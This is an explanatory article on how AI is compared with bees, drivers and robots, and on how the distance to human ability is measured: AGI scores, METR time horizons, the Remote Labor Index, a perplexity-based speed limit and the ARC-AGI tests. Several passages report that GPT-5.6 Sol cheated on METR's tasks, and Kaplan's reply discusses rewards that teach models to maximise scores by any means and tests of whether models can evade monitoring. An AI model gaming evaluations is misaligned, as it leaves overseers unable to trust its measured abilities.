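Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published the bee experiment in 2004. A bee flew into a maze and passed a sample picture of a landscape, a plant stem, a star-shaped flower or a round flower. Further in, it found four pictures, and only the one that matched the sample led to sugar water. After three days of training and about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The experimenters then changed the task so that the right answer was a different picture of the same kind as the sample. The bees still chose correctly about 60 per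 cent of the time, although nobody had trained them to sort pictures into kinds.

Shor compared the bees with an image classifier that Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues built in 2019. Given one labelled example of each of five unfamiliar kinds of object, the classifier sorted new pictures with 72.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Shor estimated that the bees' score was equivalent to about 55 per cent with five choices. The classifier needed fewer new examples than the bees, but it had first trained on tens of thousands of labelled photographs, so it needed hundreds of times more practice overall, unless evolution's contribution to the bees' preparation is also counted.

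The tasks also differ in ways that mostly favour the classifier. Its developers designed it for this job, while the bees had to work out what the experimenters wanted. A bee probably saw each picture at a resolution of no more than 20 by 20 dots from where it made its choice. Two of the four kinds of picture were of flowers that looked much alike. A bee may also sometimes recognise the right picture but fly elsewhere. One difference helped the bees, which still received sugar during the tests and so could keep learning.

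Shor was mainly interested in computing power. The estimate for the bee assumes that about a third of its brain works on the problem for five seconds:

bee: 4 × 10^9 operations per second × 5 seconds = 2 × 10^10 operations

classifier: 2 × 10^7 operations per picture

On these figures, the classifier uses a thousandth as much computation as the bee. But the second figure looks too low. Shor scaled it from a different network, ResNet-18, which shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height before most of its computation, whereas Lee's network starts with the full-size picture. The layers that Lee and colleagues describe require about 5 × 10^8 multiplications in total, which cuts the classifier's advantage to a factor of about 40. The figure for the bee could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

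The comparison mattered because Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used it in a 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She assumed that a transformative model would need roughly as much computing power as a human brain, partly because vision models seemed to match bees while using about as much computing power as a bee's brain. She then estimated what such a model would cost to train and when somebody could pay for it. Her median estimate was about 2050.

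If machines need a thousand times less computing power than brains, the same calculation gives 2035. Shor thought the evidence was too weak to support that date and suggested 2045. Rohin Shah, who summarised the study for the Alignment Newsletter, guessed that the true advantage was closer to 20 than 1,000, and also arrived at about 2045. Another reader objected to the whole approach because it assumes that someone will know what program to run by the time the hardware is affordable, which LeCun denies. A comparison with bees can suggest how large a computer a good design would need, but it does not help researchers find that design.

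### The teenager and the driverless car

LeCun's favourite comparison is the 17-year-old who learns to drive in about 20 hours. In France, 20 hours is the legal minimum of lessons for a manual car, and most learners take more. California requires 50 hours of supervised practice for drivers under 18. New drivers also crash far more often than experienced ones, so they are still learning when they get their licence.

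Driverless cars now exceed that standard in skill. By February 2026, cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven nearly 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. In a study of the first 56.7 million of those miles, the company's own researchers found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. LeCun's example therefore does not show that cars need a new kind of AI to drive themselves.

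LeCun is still right that people learn to drive much faster than machines do. Waymo's cars had covered about 20 million miles on public roads by January 2020, nearly all with a person ready to take over, and the company opened its first fully driverless service to the public that October. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 20 million miles take 800,000 hours, or 40,000 times the 20 hours that LeCun's teenager needs. That total leaves out billions of miles in simulation and the detailed maps that Waymo makes of each city. It is still about eight times the roughly 100,000 waking hours the teenager has spent looking at the world over 17 years.

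The difference between self-driving cars and human drivers shows when something unusual happens. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times. Some of these incidents happened after the company had changed the software to prevent them, whereas most learner drivers need to be told only once. In December, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and many of the cars stopped in the road while they waited for advice from remote staff.

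Walking robots have done well on unfamiliar ground. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich described a four-legged robot that learned to walk in simulation and then hiked a trail in the Alps in about the time recommended for people. In April 2026 a humanoid made by the phone company Honor ran the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human record. The fastest robot a year earlier took 2 hours 40 minutes.

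Progress on household work has been slower. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a two-armed robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It had learned from about 400 hours of recordings of similar robots in roughly 100 homes, and from much more material from other robots and the web. It could still fail to open drawers with unfamiliar handles, and it sometimes opened and shut the same drawer several times while putting things away. A year later the company reported that a newer model, with almost nothing about air fryers in its training data, could cook a sweet potato in one if a person talked it through the steps. Ten-year-olds often need similar help with a new appliance, but the ten-year-old in LeCun's example can clear a table in an unfamiliar house the first time, and no robot has yet been shown to do this reliably.

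### Is the fault in the learning, the body or the data?

The children's results in Animal-AI are the best evidence that differences in bodies don't fully explain why machines do worse. Children and programs controlled the same rolling ball, with no hands, no sense of touch and only a flat picture to see by, and the children still did much better. But the children had spent at least six years in the real world, while the programs had been trained only in the arena. The comparison therefore can't show whether the children did better because of how they learn or because of their earlier experience.

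Remote control offers a similar check on real robots. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid. For chores that NEO's software can't manage, the owner can book an employee to operate it remotely with a headset. If the employee can do a chore with the same motors and cameras, the limitation is the software rather than the hardware. The hardware still limits what an operator can do, though. When the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern tried NEO before its launch, it took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher, even though an operator controlled it throughout.

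How a model is connected to its body can matter as much as the model or the body. Bugaud raised one small model's average score on the rodent tests from 20 to 57 per cent by changing only how much history it saw, how its instructions were worded and how many moves it made at a time. The scripts may account for many of the low scores in Mecattaf and colleagues' study. Giving a current model frame-by-frame control of the ball, with the same 40 tests and as much time as the children had, would largely settle whether they do.

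Watching more video may not supply the missing physics. A model trained on SAYCam, a collection of recordings from cameras that babies wore on their heads, did only modestly on IntPhys 2, according to *Probing Where Surprise Happens*. The opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) suggests that video alone may not be enough. A baby wearing a camera also grabs, drops and chews things, and the recording doesn't capture what that feels like. Bees seem to need movement even to see well. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a model of a bee's brain, built to explain how bees learn patterns by scanning them as they fly past. Zhang's bees could do this in the maze, but Lee's classifier had only one still picture.

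## How is the distance to human ability measured?

An arena or a maze tests only a few skills at a time. To judge how far a system is from human level overall, researchers either test it on a list of mental abilities meant to cover most of the mind or give it work that people are paid to do and measure how much it can finish. The two methods can give very different results. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, helped produce one measure of each kind. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest main model, scored 57 per cent on the list of abilities and 1.7 per cent on the paid work.

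### Levels of AGI

In November 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed a simpler scale in *Levels of AGI*, which rates a system's performance separately from its generality. A system is "emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, "competent" if it is at least as good as the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it beats everyone. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging.

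A competent AGI would have to reach the median on most mental tasks. Morris and colleagues did not list those tasks, so people could use their levels to describe a system's ability but still had to judge for themselves which level it had reached.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking, leaving out physical skills. It takes its list of mental abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. Most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this theory.

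The theory yields ten broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each one 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth 2 points each. A system with all 100 points would be an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
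| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding hidden rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | Made-up facts, some kinds of fluency |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, some perception |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | Rhyme, rhythm, musical judgement |
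| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything but reading, writing and sums |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

Of the 30 points that separate the two models, 13 come from mathematics and reasoning. Another 10 come from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. The remaining 7 come from reading and writing, working memory and general knowledge.

The total depends heavily on the equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose to reward breadth. If only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, GPT-5 would score 97 per cent (29 out of 30 points) and GPT-4 would score 60 per cent. If storing memories counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would fall to 32 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

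Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part. If that is right, the lowest of the ten scores would be a better overall measure than their sum, and both models would get zero. They warn that a system scoring 90 per cent could still be severely impaired by amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

The missing 43 points also differ in how hard they are to get. A developer might gain the point for rhythm by training a model on more audio, but the ten points for storing memories depend on continual learning, a much harder problem. Some of the missing vision points are for judging whether a short video is physically plausible, as in the IntPhys 2 benchmark.

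Each ability has a maximum score. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics because the test covers only what a well-educated adult can do, and a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher. This is reasonable in a measure of the distance to human level, but it means that the total score could stay the same in a year when models improved enormously.

The zero for memory also depends on what counts as remembering. A typical task is to recall, a day later, how the user's draft novel ended. Hendrycks and colleagues give no credit for long context windows or searchable notes, which they call "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts are expensive and fail when a job takes weeks.

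GPT-5 is the newest model in the paper, and nobody seems to have published a full score for a model released in 2026. In principle anyone could, because Hendrycks and colleagues specified tasks rather than a fixed exam, and graders use the best tests available when they score a model. This should keep the score from going out of date, but two careful graders could give the same model different totals.

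### A percentile for each faculty

The AGI score compares models with an imagined adult. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing them with real adults. They list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, use the basic eight in combination.

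Burnell and colleagues propose three steps.

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning that neither the system nor its developers have seen them, and an outside body should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults. The sample should represent the population that has finished upper secondary school.
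3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of these people the system beats.

The result is ten percentiles, which are not combined into a total. A percentile is clearer than a score of 4 out of 10, because a system at the 70th percentile for memory did better than 70 of every 100 people tested. The human level is also defined explicitly, by stating which people the system is compared with.

Comparing a system with the median adult on each faculty does not determine how many faculties must reach that level at once. Burnell and colleagues say a system that beats the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real settings, but few people could do this. If the faculties were unrelated, the proportion of adults who beat the median on all ten would be (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true proportion must be higher,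 though still below half. A machine could therefore be more capable than most people and still fail this standard.

Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, DeepMind's researchers would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and may not be able to separate them. They admit that a better harness makes the model look more intelligent, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. A model that uses a file of notes as a workaround could do well on memory under DeepMind's rules and get zero under those of Hendrycks and colleagues.

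All three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems, and no full profile of a real one seems to have appeared by December 2026. Burnell and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to a shortage of good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They add that many of the good tests for other faculties were public, so a model might have trained on the answers. They said they were working with academics on new tests.

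### Work measured in human hours

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures which tasks AI can complete rather than its separate mental abilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the expert's working time, and the model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

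METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate the horizon.

1. METR pays people to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. The model tries each task six times, in a harness that gives it tools.
3. A program fits a curve to the model's successes and failures.

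The curve has the form:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is one half. The program finds the values of h and β that best fit the results. Suppose these are 4 hours and 0.7. The model should then succeed at about 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 67 per cent of two-hour tasks and 33 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon, which METR also publishes, would be one hour.

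Success rates vary more across tasks of similar length than the curve indicates. For example, METR reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, close to the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for the whole period since 2019. It doubled about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6.

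Even METR's staff found this hard to forecast. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast had drawn on the comparison with bees, now works there. In January 2026 she guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, when the best so far was about five hours. She withdrew the guess in March as much too low, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

### How uncertain are the horizons?

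METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is about 12 times the bottom, a gap of more than three and a half doublings, which would take about two years at the long-run rate. The interval is this wide because METR has too few hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the collection.

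The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, which now matter most. METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and had to estimate the others. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer.

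METR gave up on a firm number for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Counting every such attempt as a failure could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly.

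The trend in time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were consistently fast or slow. METR also averages only the successful attempts, so a task that half the testers failed can look shorter than it is. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

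Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may not add the same amount of difficulty, although METR assumes it does. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) instead estimated how difficulty rises with task length from the results of 26 AI systems, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the increase from GPT-4's horizon to o1's falls within that easier range, so the chart may overstate progress in 2023 and 2024 relative to later progress.

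METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential growth continued on tasks that a computer can check.

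### From tidy tasks to real jobs

No time horizon in hours corresponds to human-level ability, since people complete some projects that take years and fail at others that take an afternoon. If the standard were a working year of about 2,000 hours, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be seven doublings away, or about four years at the long-run rate and two at the recent one. But this estimate assumes that a year of work is like METR's tasks, only longer, and those tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

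METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with a clear goal that a program can check. Its human testers are skilled, with about five years' experience on average, but they are new to the material, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project would often be much quicker. METR also found that AI models did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it.

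Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these limits make the chart almost useless for predicting when AI will replace workers. He points out that the tasks rarely penalize mistakes or require the model to deal with anyone else, and that METR took its human times from a small sample of its staff's peers. These are strong objections to reading "12 hours" as a day and a half of somebody's job, but weaker objections to using the chart to compare models, since GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 got very different results on the same sort of tidy task.

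OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some indication of the gap by estimating how often AI agents completed real tasks from the company's researchers without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks needing four to eight hours. Success also varied by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

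The 50 per cent horizon at OpenAI by that measure was only a few hours in October, shorter than the one METR had given Opus 4.6 in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the real horizon at 80 per cent reliability as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for vague or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR's staff had expected some gap because experts work faster on familiar material, but they expected it to be no more than about tenfold.

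Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But agents seem to be improving faster at sometimes completing long tasks than at reliably completing short ones. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at the same modest success rate had more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

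Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that led Epoch's general index of ability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### The Remote Labor Index

GPT-5 scored 1.7 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI. The index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, including architectural drawings, animations, small video games and audio editing. The average project had taken almost 29 hours and cost more than $600.

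An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects that pass. Manus had the highest score in the first results, in October 2025, passing 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, later reached just under 4 per cent. Both are at least a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to the models of December 2026.

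Unlike METR's tasks, the index uses client projects that can have vague briefs, often have to look or sound right, and can't be graded by a program. An agent that did nine-tenths of an animation well but delivered a corrupted file would score nothing. A client would judge the job the same way, but this scoring hides partial progress, so a model could improve a good deal before its score changed. The index also has many projects in design, video and sound, where GPT-5 was weak in the ability profile too. A low score may therefore reflect poor visual perception and clumsy use of design software as much as an inability to manage long projects.

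Even a score of 100 per cent would leave a lot of human work untested. The projects can all be done on a computer, and they don't involve working with colleagues or maintaining a continuing relationship with the client.

### Text prediction as a yardstick

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs no human testers or judges. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested that laboratories compare their models by how well they predict text after pretraining, and agree on limits not to cross until monitoring had improved enough. His measure, log-perplexity, is the average penalty per token for prediction errors, the same quantity as the loss in the scaling law. OpenAI calculates it on code from its own codebase that it kept out of training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company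 had published in a while, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

Pachocki gave losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct next token. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.7 but, as with the scaling law, the loss does not show what they will be.

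Next-word prediction can't show the distance to human ability, because machines passed people at it years ago. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tested people on it in 2022 and found them worse than even quite small language models. Its purpose is to compare models with one another, and Pachocki thinks it will still do that when today's exams are too easy to be useful.

He himself listed the problems with using loss as a measure. Laboratories train and test on different data, the loss does not correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go. It also does not measure what a model gains after pretraining, including the ability to reason step by step.

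thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that tokenisers differ. If one laboratory cuts its text into longer pieces than another, each piece is harder to guess, and its loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. OpenAI itself changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so even its own series may not be consistent. Measuring the loss per character instead of per token would remove this problem, though not the differences in data.

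A more serious problem is that the measure misses improvements made after pretraining. According to the blog, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they are almost three years apart. By Lee's figures, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours over the same period.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Anthropic, focused on this in his reply on 4 December. He published loss curves for the Claude models and compared losses with scores on an index that Anthropic uses internally to summarise a model's abilities. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

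| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text about equally well, but reinforcement learning made o1 and o3 far more capable than GPT-4o. A limit set at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the stronger model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

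Pachocki could answer that reinforcement learning only draws out abilities a model gained in pretraining, so a model that predicts better gives it more to draw out. This view has some support, since OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, the year its models began to settle famous problems. But the laboratories also improved their reinforcement learning and tools that year, so we can't tell from the timing whether the lower loss or those improvements were responsible.

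Kaplan also objects that the measure would be easy to game once a limit depended on it. A laboratory could, for instance, stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the saved computing power for reinforcement learning. He thinks this would be worse than no limit in one respect, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score by any means, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated on METR's tasks. He would rather combine tests of finished models with direct checks on whether they can evade monitoring, records of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside the laboratories.

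## What did the ARC-AGI tests show about learning something new?

METR's tasks, paid projects and text prediction all measure what a system can already do. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in 2019 that such skill is a poor guide to intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He published this argument with a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, has since released two harder versions. The best score on the newest version rose from below 1 per cent in March 2026 to 100 per cent in November.

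### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet pointed out that a developer can reach a high level of skill at any one task by building in knowledge or by supplying practice. IBM's programmers did the first with Deep Blue, and DeepMind did the second with its Atari player, which practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days. Chollet therefore wanted to judge a system's skill against what it started with and how much practice it had. In a simplified form, his measure is:

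intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of: difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Difficulty here means how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 10 games and the other after 10,000. The first is more intelligent, unless its programmers wrote a strategy guide into it, which would count as prior knowledge and lower its score. Chollet's full version measures all these quantities by the lengths of computer programs. Nobody can calculate it exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure, so Chollet needed a test to stand in for it.

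Each of Chollet's puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, at most 30 squares by 30. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. Solvers need only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes basic geometry and the ideas that objects persist, that they can collide, and that some things act with a purpose. Young children have this knowledge, so Chollet could hope that people and machines would start roughly level.

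Chollet had less control over how much practice test-takers had had. Most people have never seen an ARC-style puzzle before they take the test, but a developer can train a model on millions of them.

### Versions 1 and 2

People find version 1 easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97 and 98 per cent on its private puzzles and together solved all of them. Machines did badly for five years. The winner of a 2020 competition with 913 teams solved about 20 per cent, using a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that making language models bigger hardly helped, and that scores rose only when models began to reason at length before answering. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.5 per cent, above the competition's target of 85, though it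 used enormous computing power.

Version 2, from March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The best team in that year's competition scored 24 per cent. By 9 June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In December, four competition teams passed 85 per cent with programs that anyone can download and run offline, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

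These scores are good evidence of learning from a few examples only if the models had not already practised on many similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that they had, whether or not their developers intended it. A model can get this practice by repeatedly inventing puzzles, solving them, checking the answers and training on the reasoning that worked. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC puzzles use this colour code, but the prompt included neither the code nor the name of the test. ARC puzzles were evidently in the model's training data, though this does not show how many there were or whether the model needed them to solve the test puzzles.

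A program can also get a middling score on version 2 without general ability. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe one with no neural network that solved 13 per cent of that version's public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. They had built in detectors for the kinds of pattern that core knowledge covers, so by Chollet's definition much of the score should be credited to prior knowledge.

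### Games without instructions

Version 3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The controls vary by game and can include five keys, an undo key and a pointer for selecting a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

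ARC Prize set up its own game studio to make the games. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they tried to write one program that solved both. If that program was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too alike. They also ran random players for up to a million moves to make sure nobody could win the later levels by luck.

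Only 25 of the games are public, and they are easier than the rest. ARC Prize uses 55 private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. It made the private games unlike the public ones so that developers would gain less from training a model on thousands of imitations of the public set.

About 500 members of the public, chosen without regard to puzzle skill, tried the games under controlled conditions. Ten people attempted each game, and untrained people solved all 135, though not everyone could solve every game. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how it picks a human player for comparison using the example of a level that four or five people completed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*,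 wrote that people reliably score over 90 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate.

### How a level is scored

A model that finishes a level earns:

score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

If the person used 10 actions and the machine 100, the score is (10/100)², or 1 per cent. If the person used 20 and the machine 25, it is (20/25)², or 64 per cent. Without the square, the scores would be 10 and 80 per cent. ARC Prize added the square to penalise players that try everything until something works. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model loses no points for reasoning at length between moves.

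The first of these cases could not happen in an official test. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human player, so it would stop this one after 50 actions and give it a score of zero. The lowest possible score for a finished level is therefore 4 per cent. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the total and the first a fifteenth.

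ARC Prize has changed two parts of the formula since launch. In March, the human figure came from the second-best of the ten players, and no level could score more than 1, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The rules published in April set an easier standard by using the middle player among those who finished the level, or the slower of the middle two if the number is even. They also raised the cap on the ratio to 1.15, so a model that needs slightly fewer actions than the person on one level can make up for a poor result on another, although no game can earn more than 100 per cent in total. The human standard is still higher than the performance of a typical person who tried the level, because it excludes those who didn't finish.

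### Eight months of scores

ARC Prize now tests leading models with two harnesses. The standard harness is simple software that is the same for every model, and its only memory is whatever notes the model carries forward. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, uses the memory features that each company builds for its own models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
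|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best of four leading models | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The jump from 30.2 to 99.9 per cent reflects both a better model and a better harness. On the standard harness alone, the best score rose from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent in eight months. Claude Fable 5.2 held that record in December, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. These standard-harness scores are not perfectly consistent either. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions that the foundation reworded its standard prompt to invite models to pass on notes from one move to the next, and did not retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. Some of the earliest scores might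 have been a little higher with the new wording.

In July, Alberto extended the trend and concluded that models would master the test by the end of the year. They did so in eight weeks with the provider adapter.

### The dispute over memory

ARC Prize first looked for the cause of the low scores in the models' reasoning. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May, its staff reviewed 160 attempts by GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18 per cent. They compared each move with the reasoning behind it. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, they found three systematic kinds of error that explained why both models stayed below 1 per cent.

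OpenAI's researchers found another cause when they examined attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reasoned for a long time before each move but made little progress. They traced much of its confusion to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

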